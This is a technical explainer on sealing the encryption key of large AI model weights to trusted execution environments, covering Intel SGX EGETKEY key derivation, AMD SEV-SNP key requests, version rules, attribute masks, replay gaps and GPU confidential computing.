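# Sealing model weight keys to trusted execution environments and keeping them usable across updates and host moves

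## What sealing does for an encrypted model's key

Sealing lets a program keep a secret on a disk that somebody else controls. The program encrypts the secret with a key that the processor computes from a secret value inside the chip and the identity of the running code. The same code on the same chip can get the same key again later, so nobody has to store the key or send it over a network. Different code, or the same code on another chip, gets a different key.

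Sealing can help protect AI models on rented machines. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who can read the weights file can copy and run the model. The company that owns the weights often does not own the computers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model owner from the service provider, which supplies the machines. The owner can encrypt the file before the provider gets it, but the program that serves the model needs the decryption key, and needs it again after every restart because its memory is empty. Sealing lets the program store the key between restarts.

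As an example, an 800 GB weight file is encrypted under a single 256-bit key, called the weight key. A signed program serves the model on a machine called host A. Later, the owner updates the program, the provider patches the machine, and finally the service moves to host B. Each change interferes with sealing differently.

### The parts and their names

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor protects running code from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. In *SoK*, Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) compared 31 TEE designs and found no single accepted definition, but they found four services that most designs offer some part of: a launch that outsiders can verify, isolation while the code runs, protected access to devices, and secure storage. Sealing is part of secure storage, and only 10 of the 31 designs discuss it explicitly.

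A TEE can hold a single program, as in Intel SGX, or a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, as in AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The first kind is called an enclave and the second a confidential VM, which Intel calls a trust domain (TD). Usage varies, and Schneider and colleagues use "enclave" for both. The host is the physical machine plus all the software that runs on it outside the TEE, such as the hypervisor that starts and stops virtual machines. The model owner does not trust the host.

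The sealing key depends on the identity of the code, which is commonly either a measurement or a signer identity. A measurement is a hash of the code and initial data that the host loads into the TEE. Intel's 2013 description of SGX, *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues), defines it as a SHA-256 digest of a log that covers the contents of every memory page, its position and its security flags, so changing one byte changes the measurement. The signer identity is a hash of the signer's public key, so all programs from one signer share it.

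The signer gives each release a security version number (SVN) to distinguish flawed releases from repaired ones, and raises it when a release fixes a security flaw. The SVN is separate from the product version, so several releases with different features can have the same SVN. The program on host A starts at SVN 4.

An attestation is signed or authenticated evidence of which code runs in a TEE and on what platform. It lets the owner check a remote machine before sending it anything. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything the TEE's security depends on: the processor, microcode, firmware and the code inside the TEE. Flaws turn up in all of these. TCB recovery means patching a flawed TCB and giving the patched platform new keys and attestations that the unpatched one cannot produce.

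### From the first start to the restart

Anati and colleagues describe a life cycle for secrets in SGX that starts with an empty program, because the software ships without any sensitive data in it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out a similar release procedure for a confidential VM with GPUs. Put together and applied to the weight key, the steps are these:

1. The model owner generates the weight key, 32 random bytes, and encrypts the 800 GB file with it. The encrypted file goes onto host A's disk. The owner keeps the key in a key service of its own.
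2. Host A starts the serving program in a TEE, and the platform measures the program as it loads.
3. The owner's verifier sends the program a fresh random number. The program creates a temporary public and private key pair and obtains an attestation that covers both the random number and a hash of the public key. The random number stops the host from presenting an old attestation as a new one.
4. The verifier checks that the code is an approved release, that its SVN is at least 4 and that the platform has its patches. If all this holds, the key service encrypts the weight key to the program's public key and sends it.
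5. The program obtains its sealing key, encrypts the weight key under it, writes the result to disk and erases the sealing key from memory. The encrypted result is the sealed copy.
6. The machine restarts and the TEE's memory is lost. The program loads again, derives the same sealing key from the same inputs and opens the sealed copy. No server takes part.

The last step is the reason to seal at all. The service can come back at three in the morning while the key service is down. It also means that the owner has no say in the restart: an owner who has lost confidence in host A since step 4 cannot refuse the key, because the key is already there. (The alternative is to repeat steps 2 to 4 at every start, which gives the owner that say and makes every start depend on the key service.)

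"Sealing" has a second meaning in some recent papers. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), which describes a storage system for confidential VMs, uses it for step 4, in which an outside party encrypts data to a key that an attested VM has just generated. That key disappears with the VM, whereas sealing in steps 5 and 6 needs a key that the TEE can derive again after a restart.

### One small key over one large file

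The weight key never changes when the sealing key does, because there are two layers of encryption. Write *W* for the weights, *K*w for the weight key and *K*s for the sealing key. The disk then holds two things:

- Enc(*K*w, *W*), the encrypted weights, 800 GB
- Enc(*K*s, *K*w), the sealed copy, a few hundred bytes

The sealed copy is small because the key it holds is only 32 bytes. A common cipher such as AES-GCM turns the key into 60 bytes: 32 of ciphertext, 12 for a value that must differ at each encryption, and 16 for a tag used to detect tampering. The rest of the sealed copy is a header that records how to derive the sealing key. When the sealing key changes, the program reseals the weight key by decrypting the old sealed copy and encrypting the same weight key under the new sealing key. Resealing doesn't require re-encrypting the 800 GB of weights.

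Without the second layer, the program would encrypt the weights directly under the sealing key and have to re-encrypt the whole file at each change. Sommer and colleagues measured read speeds inside a confidential VM of 4.10 GB/s through LUKS, the usual Linux disk encryption, and 6.56 GB/s without encryption. At 4.10 GB/s, reading and decrypting 800 GB takes 195 seconds. Their own system writes encrypted data at up to 6.6 GiB/s (about 7.1 GB/s), so writing the file back takes at least another 113 seconds. On these fast local drives, the two passes take about five minutes if run one after the other, and the two versions take up 1.6 TB of disk space while both exist. On a network volume that runs at 500 MB/s, each pass takes 27 minutes.

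Five minutes is bearable now and then. The better reason for using two layers is that a sealing key belongs to one machine. Without them, an owner with two hundred hosts would need two hundred different encryptions of the same 800 GB file. With two layers, all the hosts can use one encrypted file, and only the sealed copies of its key differ.

The arrangement predates these TEEs and goes back to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that computer makers have long built into PCs. A TPM records measurements of the software that boots the machine and releases a sealed secret only if they match the measurements it was sealed to. TPMs have little storage, so, as Schneider and colleagues explain, the usual practice is to encrypt bulk data under a symmetric key and seal only that key. TEEs adopted the idea but changed what the secret depends on. Anati and colleagues object that anyone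 who seals an application's secret to a TPM has to evaluate the whole software stack underneath the application, whereas SGX measures the application itself. Most TPMs also sit outside the processor and connect to it over an unprotected bus that an attacker with the right equipment can tap, while SGX derives its sealing keys inside the processor.

### What the host can still do

The host has full control of the disk that stores the encrypted weights and the sealed copy of the key. It also controls which software starts and when.

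| What the host does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Copies the encrypted weights and the sealed copy | It has ciphertext and no key |
| Alters bytes in the sealed copy | The tag no longer matches and the program rejects the copy |
| Deletes the sealed copy | The program must get the weight key from the owner again |
| Puts back an older sealed copy | The tag matches, and the program cannot tell from the copy alone that it is old |
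| Starts an old signed release of the program | That release can open any sealed copy whose sealing key it can derive |
| Refuses to run the program at all | The service stops and the weight key stays secret |

Sealing protects the key's confidentiality and integrity, but it does not guarantee availability or freshness, meaning that the sealed copy is the latest one. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen et al., 2025) notes that the threat model for confidential VMs excludes availability because the adversary controls the computing resources and can always withhold them.

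The more awkward gap is that sealing does not ensure freshness, so the host can replay an old sealed copy of the weight key. If the key has not changed, the host gains little, because the old copy holds the same key as the new one. But if the owner has since replaced a faulty model and given the new weights a new key, the host can restore the old weight file and the old sealed copy together, and the program will serve the faulty model. Sommer and colleagues describe this kind of case, a rollback to weights with a known backdoor, and add that confidential VMs have no local hardware feature for detecting it. Anati and colleagues likewise say that replay protection in SGX needs a further service, such as a counter that can only go up.

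Sealing also may not protect the key from attacks on the hardware itself. Schneider and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no TEE design defended against an attacker who takes the chip apart or disturbs its clock and voltage to cause faults. Most commercial designs also did not aim to stop side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing. An attacker who gets a TEE's secrets this way can get the weight key too, because the program has to hold it in memory to use it.

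### New code, a patched platform, another machine

A sealing key stays the same only as long as its inputs do, and in normal operation they change.

New code is the most common reason for a sealing key to change. If the key depends on the measurement, every rebuild of the program produces a new one. In a confidential VM, the measured code can include much more than the program. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists the bootloader, kernel, drivers and startup configuration among the parts that alter the measurements when changed, so a routine kernel patch also changes the key. If the key depends on the signer identity and the SVN instead, it changes only with a security release, such as the step from SVN 4 to SVN 5, and not with ordinary releases.

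The general rule for that step is that a program may derive the sealing keys for its own version and older ones, but not for newer ones. The program at SVN 5 can request the sealing key for SVN 4, open the copy of the weight key that its predecessor sealed, and reseal it under its own key for SVN 5. If the program at SVN 4 requests the key for SVN 5, the request fails. This restriction is needed because SVN 5 was created to fix a flaw in SVN 4, and somebody who exploits that flaw to take over the old program should not be able to read what the new one writes.

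The rule does not protect copies sealed earlier. The sealed copy from SVN 4 contains the same weight key as its replacement, so if the host kept a duplicate, the old program can still open it on host A. This matters more for weights than for a password, because the owner could cancel a password and issue another but cannot cancel weights. Encrypting the weights again under a new weight key does not protect the old encrypted file if the host has kept that too.

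Sealing keys can also depend on the security versions of the platform's firmware and microcode, so that flawed firmware cannot derive the keys of its patched successor. Patched firmware can still derive the older keys, so after a patch, host A can unseal the model's key with the old sealing key and reseal it with the new one.

Version numbers do not help with a move to host B. Intel (2016) explains that each SGX processor receives its own keys during manufacture, and that its sealing keys derive partly from one that Intel itself does not know. Host B therefore cannot derive host A's sealing key, whatever software it runs. Either a TEE still running on host A or the owner's key service has to send the weight key to host B. If host A is destroyed, every copy sealed there is useless, which is a good reason for the owner to have kept the key in step 1.

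### Where the GPU comes in

Large models run on GPUs, and recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode. Gu and colleagues explain that this mode requires a VM-based CPU TEE, such as TDX or SEV-SNP, so an SGX enclave by itself is not enough.

The program in the confidential VM unseals the weight key and decrypts the weights in the VM's protected memory, so the key never has to leave the CPU side. The program then has to send the weights to the GPU over a link that the host can tap. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the driver in the VM and the GPU's firmware agree on a session key when the VM starts. The driver encrypts the data under session keys and puts it in a bounce buffer, a stretch of memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the data from the buffer and decrypts it. Blackwell GPUs can instead encrypt the link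 itself if the CPU supports this, though Sommer and colleagues say the necessary hardware is not yet widely available.

An 800 GB model needs several GPUs. On Hopper systems with eight GPUs, traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also reports. On both, the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that access controls restrict who can read that memory, and that encrypting it would slow every pass through the model too much.

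NVIDIA's white paper and its current key-release guide describe no sealing function in the GPU. The GPU has a secret burned into it at the factory, but according to Gu and colleagues, this is used to establish the device's identity and back its attestations. The keys that protect data on the GPU are temporary, and the hardware destroys them when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. NVIDIA's release procedure sends the model key to the confidential VM. Sealing a key so that it survives a restart is therefore a job for the CPU's TEE. After each restart, the program opens the key's sealed copy of a few hundred bytes almost instantly, then takes three minutes or more to read 800 GB of weights back in for the GPUs.

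## Deriving a sealing key in Intel SGX

On an SGX machine, a program gets its sealing key by executing a processor instruction called EGETKEY. Only code inside an enclave can use this instruction, and the processor raises a fault if the host's own software tries. Intel (2026) lists all the instruction's steps in its software developer's manual, so a developer can work out exactly which changes to a program or a machine will change the key.

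The program gives EGETKEY two addresses, both in the enclave's protected memory. The first holds a 512-byte structure called a KEYREQUEST, in which the program describes the key it wants. The processor writes the 128-bit key to the second address. The request starts with a number that selects one of five kinds of key. The sealing key is number 4, and the others are for attestation and for launching enclaves.

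### From the request to the key

Suppose that the program on host A, at SVN 4, has just received the weight key from its owner and wants to seal it.

1. The program executes EREPORT, a companion instruction that describes the running enclave. From the result it reads its own SVN, which SGX calls ISVSVN (ISV stands for independent software vendor), and the security version of the processor and its microcode, called CPUSVN.
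2. The program fills in the KEYREQUEST. It enters both versions, a random value called KEYID, and a set of switches called KEYPOLICY that selects which parts of the enclave's identity the key will depend on. It also enters masks that select which of the enclave's settings will count.
3. The processor checks that both addresses lie in this enclave's own memory and that the reserved fields are zero. If not, it raises a fault.
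4. The processor compares the requested versions with the current ones. If either is too high, it returns an error code and no key.
5. The processor looks up the identity values that KEYPOLICY selects and puts zeros in place of the others.
6. The processor combines all of this with its own built-in secrets, derives the key and writes it to the second address.

Step 5 stops a program from impersonating another one. The KEYREQUEST has switches for including the enclave's measurement and signer identity, but no fields for supplying their values. The processor takes those values from a record that it made while the enclave was loading, which software cannot access. A program therefore can't request a key that depends on another program's measurement.

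The built-in secrets in step 6 include the fuse key that Intel says it does not know, so Intel cannot compute a customer's sealing keys from its manufacturing records alone.

When the error in step 4 occurs, the processor leaves the memory at the second address unchanged. A program that ignores the error code would then encrypt the weight key under whatever bytes were already there. If those bytes were zeros, anyone could decrypt the sealed copy.

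The sealing key is also shorter than the weight key, at 128 bits rather than 256. Someone with the sealed copy would need to try up to 2^128 keys to open it, which is still far too many to try in practice. Oasis, a blockchain project, has a library function that expands EGETKEY's output to 256 bits for ciphers that take a longer key, but the expanded key is no harder to guess than the original 128-bit one.

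### What the key depends on

Intel lists these inputs to a sealing key. "Enclave record" means the processor's record of the enclave, which Intel calls the SECS.

| Input | Where the value comes from | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fused secret | Processor | Always |
| Owner epoch | A register that the machine's owner can set | Always |
| Kind of key (KEYNAME) | Request | Always |
| MRENCLAVE, the measurement | Enclave record | If KEYPOLICY bit 0 is 1 |
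| MRSIGNER, the signer identity | Enclave record | If KEYPOLICY bit 1 is 1 |
| ISVPRODID, a product number that the signer assigns | Enclave record | Unless KEYPOLICY bit 2 is 1 |
| ISVSVN, the program's security version | Request, up to the program's own SVN | Always |
| CPUSVN, the platform's security version | Request, up to the current version | Always |
| ATTRIBUTES, the enclave's mode and features | Enclave record, filtered by a mask in the request | Two bits always, the rest if the mask selects them |
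| MISCSELECT, the extra details saved when an exception interrupts the enclave | Enclave record, filtered by a mask | The bits that the mask selects |
| CET_ATTRIBUTES, settings for control-flow protection | Enclave record, filtered by a mask | On processors that have the feature |
| KEYID, 32 bytes | Request | Always |
| KEYPOLICY and the masks themselves | Request | Always |
| Padding | Enclave record | Always |
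| CONFIGID and CONFIGSVN | Enclave record and request respectively | If KEYPOLICY bit 3 is 1 |
| ISVFAMILYID | Enclave record | If KEYPOLICY bit 4 is 1 |
| ISVEXTPRODID | Enclave record | If KEYPOLICY bit 5 is 1 |

KEYID lets one program have many sealing keys. Intel says its purpose is to protect against key wear-out, the loss of safety when one key encrypts too much data. A fresh random KEYID for each sealing gives each sealed copy its own key. KEYID can also give each purpose its own key, as in Oasis' *egetkey.rs*, which hashes a text label into KEYID.

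The owner epoch exists for machines that change owners. As Anati and colleagues explain, changing this value changes every key that software can get from the processor, and restoring it brings the old keys back. The provider owns a rented machine, so it can make every sealed copy on host A unreadable and later undo the change. Doing so doesn't reveal the weight key.

The masks and KEYPOLICY are themselves inputs to the key derivation, so two requests that differ in either produce different keys, even when they select the same values from the enclave.

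### Fields that Intel added later

The last three rows of the table belong to the Key Separation and Sharing (KSS) extension. Intel added it after the first SGX processors, and its fields appear in the current manual but not in the corresponding table in Intel's *SGX Instruction References*, which comes from an older edition. A program can use these fields only if the processor supports KSS and the enclave has its KSS attribute switched on. Otherwise, a request raises a fault if it uses them or sets KEYPOLICY bit 2 to leave out the product number.

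Two of the fields are 16-byte identifiers that the signer assigns. ISVEXTPRODID is a longer product number, and ISVFAMILYID identifies a group of products. An owner can let three related programs, but no others from the same signer, open the same sealed copies by giving the three programs one family ID, including that ID in the key derivation and leaving out the individual product number.

CONFIGID is different because the host supplies it when it creates the enclave. It specifies what additional content the program may accept after loading. (One passage of Intel's manual gives its length as 32 bytes, but the data layouts and the EGETKEY listing give 64.) If one signed program can serve any of several models, CONFIGID could be the hash of a file that describes one model and includes the hash of its weights. Each model would then have its own sealing key.

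The program has to check that the description file it loads matches the hash in CONFIGID, because the processor doesn't compare CONFIGID with anything. A plain hash also changes with every new model file, and after each change the program can't unseal what it sealed before. Intel's alternative is to put the hash of a signing key in CONFIGID and use CONFIGSVN as a version number for the signed content. CONFIGSVN follows the same rule as the program's SVN, but the host supplies it too, so the program should check it against the version in the signed content before relying on any key that depends on it.

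### Which of versions 3, 4 and 5 can get the key

The program on host A sealed the weight key with a request for ISVSVN 4. Suppose the host has kept an old release at ISVSVN 3, and the owner later ships one at ISVSVN 5. All three releases have the same signer and product number. If each makes the same request on host A, the results are as follows.

| Program that makes the request | Key depends on signer identity | Key depends on measurement |
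|---|---|---|
| SVN 3 | Error, no key | Error, no key |
| SVN 4, same build | The right key | The right key |
| SVN 4, another build | The right key | A different key |
| SVN 5 | The right key | A different key |

At SVN 3, the processor returns the error SGX_INVALID_ISVSVN because the requested SVN, 4, is greater than the program's own. At SVN 5, the request succeeds. If the key depends on the signer identity, the processor derives it using the requested SVN instead of the program's own, so the program gets the same key it got at SVN 4. If the key depends on the measurement, the new code has a new measurement and gets a different key, which can't decrypt data sealed at SVN 4.

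The host controls the disk, so it can try to get around the check by changing the version number stored with the sealed copy from 4 to 3 and starting the old program. EGETKEY then succeeds, because version 3 is allowed. But the version number is also an input to the key, so the old program gets the key for version 3, which can't open the copy sealed at version 4.

A program can also choose to seal at a lower version than its own. Anati and colleagues describe this as setting the minimum SVN that may open the data. If the owner wants the option to roll back from version 5 to version 4 after a failed release, version 5 can keep sealing at 4 for a while, although this also lets version 4 open version 5's sealed copies.

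A similar rule applies to CPUSVN, a 128-bit value that reflects the microcode and several other components. Intel warns that software cannot compare two CPUSVNs arithmetically. The processor makes the comparison and accepts an earlier value if each component is now the same or newer. Some 128-bit values are not valid, so a program should copy CPUSVN from EREPORT rather than make one up.

### What to store beside the ciphertext

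To open the sealed copy after a restart, the program must make the same request again, so it has to save the parts of the request that it couldn't otherwise reconstruct. Fortanix's *Example*, from the documentation of a toolkit for writing SGX programs in Rust, does this with a small structure called SealData:

| Field | Size | Use when opening |
|---|---|---|
| rand | 16 bytes | Half of KEYID |
| isvsvn | 2 bytes | The program version to request |
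| cpusvn | 16 bytes | The platform version to request |
| attributes | 16 bytes | Comparison with the current enclave |
| miscselect | 4 bytes | Comparison with the current enclave |

The 54 bytes are not secret. The host can read them but still can't derive the key, because it can't execute EGETKEY as this program. If the host changes the random bytes or a version number, the program derives a different key or gets an error, and can't decrypt the copy. The owner should still back up the 54 bytes with the ciphertext, because nobody can repeat the request without the random bytes.

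The last two fields are only for checking. A request can contain a mask for the attributes but not the attributes themselves, and the processor always uses those of the running enclave. If they have changed since the data was sealed, EGETKEY still reports success but returns the wrong key. Fortanix's code therefore compares the saved attributes with the current ones before calling EGETKEY and returns an error if they differ.

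The program's code contains the rest of the request: the policy (Fortanix uses the measurement), the masks, and a fixed label that fills the other half of KEYID. This keeps the stored structure small, but it makes those values part of the storage format, so a later release that changes a label or mask must also keep the old value to open old copies.

Intel's own software development kit (SDK) stores much more. Its sealed data starts with the complete KEYREQUEST, including the policy and masks, according to the layout reproduced by Apache Teaclave, an open-source project that has ported the SDK to Rust. The size fields and 16-byte tag bring the header to 560 bytes, so a sealed copy of the 32-byte weight key is 592 bytes long. The SDK's sealing function can also attach text that it authenticates but doesn't encrypt. The program could use this text to record the hash of the key's weight file,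 and so detect if someone pairs the key with another file.

### The SDK's default policy and masks

The SDK's ordinary sealing function, sgx_seal_data, fills in the KEYREQUEST for the program. It uses the signer identity by default, so version 5 could open the weight key that version 4 sealed on host A. To use the measurement or different masks, the program calls sgx_seal_data_ex, described as the expert version in the copy of the SDK's header file kept by CrySP, a research group at the University of Waterloo.

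The default masks ignore most of the enclave's settings. According to a comment in Apache's port of SDK version 1.8, they leave out bits with no security implications so that sealed data can migrate. The mask for the 64 flag bits in ATTRIBUTES is FF0000000000000B in hexadecimal, which keeps the top eight bits and bits 0, 1 and 3. The mask for MISCSELECT keeps only the top four of its 32 bits.

Bit 0 of the flags is INIT, which the processor sets when an enclave has finished loading. Bit 1 is DEBUG, which marks an enclave whose memory a debugger can read. The processor filters the attributes as follows:

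counted attributes = (mask OR 3) AND enclave's attributes

The number 3 has bits 0 and 1 set, so INIT and DEBUG always affect the key, whatever mask the program chose. AEX-Notify is a good example of how the rest of the mask works, because it can become available on an existing machine. It lets an enclave learn that it has been interrupted, and Intel notes that some processors may start to offer it after a microcode update. It uses bit 10 of the flags. A normal 64-bit enclave has bits 0 and 2 set, so its flags value is 5.

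| How the host starts the program | Flags | Counted with an all-ones mask | Counted with the SDK's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| With AEX-Notify on | 405 | 405 | 1 |
| In debug mode | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Turning on AEX-Notify changes the key with an all-ones mask, such as the one Fortanix uses, but not with the SDK's mask. Turning on debug mode changes the key with either mask.

The SDK's masks are the safer choice for a service that must restart unattended, because few changes to the machine can disturb the key. An all-ones mask separates data that the program sealed under different operating conditions, but this has no obvious benefit for the weight key. The owner should also check the key policy when turning on KSS. Apache's port of SDK version 2.4 defines a combined setting for CONFIGID, ISVFAMILYID and ISVEXTPRODID, and a program whose key depends on all three loses access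 to its old sealed copies if any of them changes.

### Mistakes and how they appear at run time

Some mistakes produce an error as soon as the program restarts. Others only appear as a damaged file, or don't appear at all.

| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| EGETKEY raises a fault | A misaligned address, a reserved field that isn't zero, or KSS fields in an enclave without KSS |
| SGX_INVALID_ISVSVN | The copy comes from a newer version of the program, or CONFIGSVN is too high |
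| SGX_INVALID_CPUSVN | The platform is older than when the program sealed the copy, or the value isn't valid |
| EGETKEY succeeds, but the tag on the sealed copy doesn't match | A changed measurement, attribute, mask, policy, label or owner epoch, another processor, or actual tampering |
| Everything succeeds | Possibly a seal that is too weak |

Intel allows processors to run the checks in any order, so different processors can report different error codes for a request with two faults.

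If a program seals the weight key with an all-ones attribute mask, any change to the enclave's attributes changes the sealing key. Suppose the software that starts the enclave turns on every feature the processor offers, and the provider installs a microcode update on host A that makes AEX-Notify available. At the next start the attributes are different, so EGETKEY succeeds but returns a different key. The tag then doesn't match, and the failure looks like tampering in the log. ATTRIBUTES also includes the extended processor features that an enclave may use, such as wider vector registers, and these can cause the same failure when a firmware setting or a new operating system enables them.

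If the host can start the program with the new feature off, the old attributes return, and the program can open the sealed copy and reseal it with a narrower mask. Otherwise, the program has to request the weight key from the owner's key service again. The signer can prevent the problem by fixing the relevant attributes in the enclave's signed description, but the enclave then needs a new signature whenever the owner wants to use a new feature.

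The processor always includes the DEBUG bit when it derives a sealing key, even if the mask leaves it out. The owner's program therefore gets a different sealing key in debug mode and can't open the sealed copy of the weight key. Otherwise, the host could start the signed program in debug mode, unless the signature rules that out, wait for it to unseal the weight key and read the key from memory.

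The mistake can still lose data. The mask is an input to key derivation, so if a developer adds the missing bit in the next release, every sealing key changes and the old copies no longer open. The new release has to open them using the old mask and reseal them using the new one. The DEBUG protection covers only sealed copies. The processor won't prevent the owner from sending the weight key to an enclave that the host can read, so the owner's verifier has to check the DEBUG bit in the attestation before the owner first sends the key.

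Suppose the release after version 4 fixes a flaw that let an attacker read the program's memory, but the signer forgets to raise the SVN. Both releases have SVN 4 and can derive the same sealing keys. The host can keep the flawed release, give it the sealed copies that the fixed one writes, and exploit the flaw to get the weight key. The service works normally throughout. The same happens if the SVN rises but the program always requests a key for an old SVN, for example because a developer left the field at zero or the program copies the key request from the old sealed copy when it reseals.

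Because nothing fails, the owner has to test for this before each security release by starting the previous release with a copy of the weight key sealed by the new one. Unsealing should return SGX_INVALID_ISVSVN. If the previous release opens the copy, the SVN is not preventing older releases from opening newly sealed data.

A KEYREQUEST that is all zeros except for the key type leaves both identity switches in the policy off, and Intel's listing contains no check that would reject it. The key then depends on neither the measurement nor the signer identity, only on inputs such as the product number and the versions. The host could write its own enclave, sign it with its own key, give it the same product number and a high SVN, and derive the owner's sealing key. Here too, the owner's program would run without error. The owner could catch the mistake by trying to open the sealed copy with an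 enclave from a different signer, which should fail.

### Holding the key for a large model

Running an 800 GB model inside an SGX enclave is hardly practical. Enclave memory comes from a limited area that the machine's firmware sets aside, and 800 GB would fill about 195 million of its 4 KB pages. The operating system can move pages to ordinary memory and back, but the processor has to encrypt or decrypt each one, and it would do so repeatedly because a model keeps rereading its weights. Each processor also has a maximum enclave size, which software can look up (Intel, 2023). NVIDIA's confidential GPUs require a confidential VM rather than an enclave.

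An enclave is much better suited to holding the weight key for another program that runs the model. Intel's Key Management Reference Application is a proof of concept of a similar design for web servers. It keeps a private key in an SGX enclave, and the web server NGINX uses the key through PKCS #11, a standard interface for devices and software that hold keys. A central key server supplies the keys.

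After a restart, the enclave would unseal the weight key, check an attestation from the confidential VM that runs the model, and send the key to the VM over an encrypted connection. On Intel machines, this lets SGX provide a sealed key to a TDX confidential VM. The enclave could instead keep the key and decrypt the weights for the VM, but then all 800 GB would have to pass through the enclave at every start.

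Most software updates don't affect the seal in this arrangement, because the enclave contains only the code for unsealing, checking attestations and sending the key. That code changes far less often than the kernel, drivers and model server in the VM. But the enclave releases the weight key only to VMs whose measurements are on its approved list, and that list has to change whenever the VM does. If the list is part of the enclave's code, every kernel patch in the VM also changes the enclave's measurement. If the owner signs the list as a separate file, the code can stay the same, but the enclave needs a way to reject old lists, because the host could use one to bring back a VM with a known flaw.

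## Deriving a sealing key in AMD SEV-SNP

An SGX program gets its sealing key from a processor instruction. On an AMD machine, a program in a confidential VM requests the key from the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor whose firmware manages the confidential VMs. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines this request. Several inputs that SGX always includes in a key are optional in this request, so a program can receive a valid key that other VMs on the same machine can also derive.

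### How the request reaches the firmware

Suppose that host A is an AMD machine, and that the program at SVN 4 has just received the weight key. Its VM runs Linux. AMD engineer Brijesh Singh wrote the Linux call for requesting a key, SNP_GET_DERIVED_KEY, and Singh (2022), in *Add support to derive key*, shows most of the following steps in code:

1. The program fills in a 32-byte structure that describes the key it wants, and passes it to the Linux driver through the device file /dev/sev-guest.
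2. The driver puts the structure into a message called MSG_KEY_REQ and encrypts it with AES-256-GCM, under a key that only the VM and the firmware have.
3. The host's hypervisor passes the message to the firmware.
4. The firmware decrypts the message, checks the fields against their limits, derives a 256-bit key and encrypts its reply.
5. The hypervisor passes the reply back. The driver decrypts it, copies it to the program and erases its own copies.
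6. The program checks the status in the reply, encrypts the weight key under the new sealing key, and erases the sealing key.

A VM Platform Communication Key (VMPCK) protects the messages. The firmware generates four of these keys when the VM starts and puts them in a page of the VM's encrypted memory, where the hypervisor can't read them. Each message also has a sequence number, so the hypervisor can't present an old reply as a new one, though it can still block messages.

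The reply is 64 bytes long. The first four bytes hold a status code and the last 32 hold the key, but AMD defines the key field only for status 0. Singh's code copies the whole reply to the program without checking the status. If the program doesn't check it either, it makes the same mistake as one that ignores an error from EGETKEY.

### The fields and their limits

The structure has five fields and four reserved bytes.

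| Field | Size | What it sets | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| root_key_select | 4 bytes | The secret from which the firmware derives the key | Reserved bits must be zero |
| guest_field_select | 8 bytes | Which optional inputs count | Reserved bits must be zero |
| vmpl | 4 bytes | A privilege level inside the VM | Not more privileged than the caller's own level |
| guest_svn | 4 bytes | The program's security version | Not above the SVN in the VM's signed ID block |
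| tcb_version | 8 bytes | The platform's security version | Not above the committed version |

SEV-SNP can divide one VM into four VM privilege levels (VMPLs), from 0, the most privileged, to 3. Code at level 2 can request keys for levels 2 and 3, but not for 0 or 1, so a small trusted component at level 0 can have a sealing key that an operating system at a less privileged level can't derive. Each level has its own VMPCK. According to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation, the driver sometimes has to wipe its VMPCK, and an administrator can then reload the driver with another level's key. After that, the firmware should treat the caller as less privileged and refuse requests for level 0, so a program that sealed at level 0 may not be able to open its sealed copy until the VM restarts.

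The limit on guest_svn works like the one on ISVSVN in SGX.

The tcb_version field contains separate security versions for the Secure Processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. Their positions in the field differ between processor generations, so a program should copy the value from its attestation report instead of assembling one. The report includes both the current and the committed version, which differ while new firmware is provisional, meaning the provider can still roll it back. A key can't depend on the provisional version, so a rollback doesn't make a sealed copy unreadable.

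The bits of guest_field_select control the optional inputs:

| Bit | Value (hex) | Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Guest policy, the rules for what the host may do with the VM | Launch |
| 1 | 2 | Image ID, 16 bytes | ID block |
| 2 | 4 | Family ID, 16 bytes | ID block |
| 3 | 8 | Measurement | Calculated by the firmware at launch |
| 4 | 10 | Guest SVN | The guest_svn field |
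| 5 | 20 | TCB version | The tcb_version field |
| 6 to 63 | | Reserved | |

It's easy to fill in a version but forget to set its bit. If guest_svn is 4 but bit 4 is off, the firmware doesn't mix the number into the key. The program at SVN 3 can then get the same key, and nothing reports an error. SGX always mixes the program's SVN into the key.

This table follows revision 1.57 of the specification, from January 2025, but AMD now lists revision 1.58, from May 2025, as the latest. Newer tools for SEV-SNP guests can also put a launch mitigation vector in the request, a set of bits that stand for fixes to firmware vulnerabilities. The Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs-firmware-sev-vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an interface for reading which fixes the firmware supports and has verified. Including the vector in the key would presumably give a VM that started with a fix a different key from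 one that started without it. The structure that Singh added to Linux in 2022 has no field for the vector, so the owner should check that the VM's kernel supports it before relying on it.

Whatever the program selects, the key always depends on the root secret, the VMPL, the signer's key, the selection bits and a 32-byte value called host data. The hypervisor supplies the host data when it launches the VM. If the provider changes this value, deliberately or not, every sealing key in the VM changes, as with the owner epoch in SGX. If the host data contains a hash of the VM's configuration, changing the configuration also changes the keys.

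### The three root secrets

The program can choose between three secrets as the root of the key.

| Root | Where it comes from | Same key after a restart? | Tied to one chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key) | Secrets unique to the chip, and a TCB version | Yes, on the same chip | Yes |
| VLEK (Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key) | A seed that AMD keeps for one cloud provider, and a TCB version | Yes, while the machine has a VLEK from the same seed | No |
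| VMRK (VM Root Key) | A random number generator, at each launch | No, unless a migration agent supplies the same VMRK again | No |

The VCEK is the usual choice for sealing and the closest to SGX sealing. It also normally signs the machine's attestation reports.

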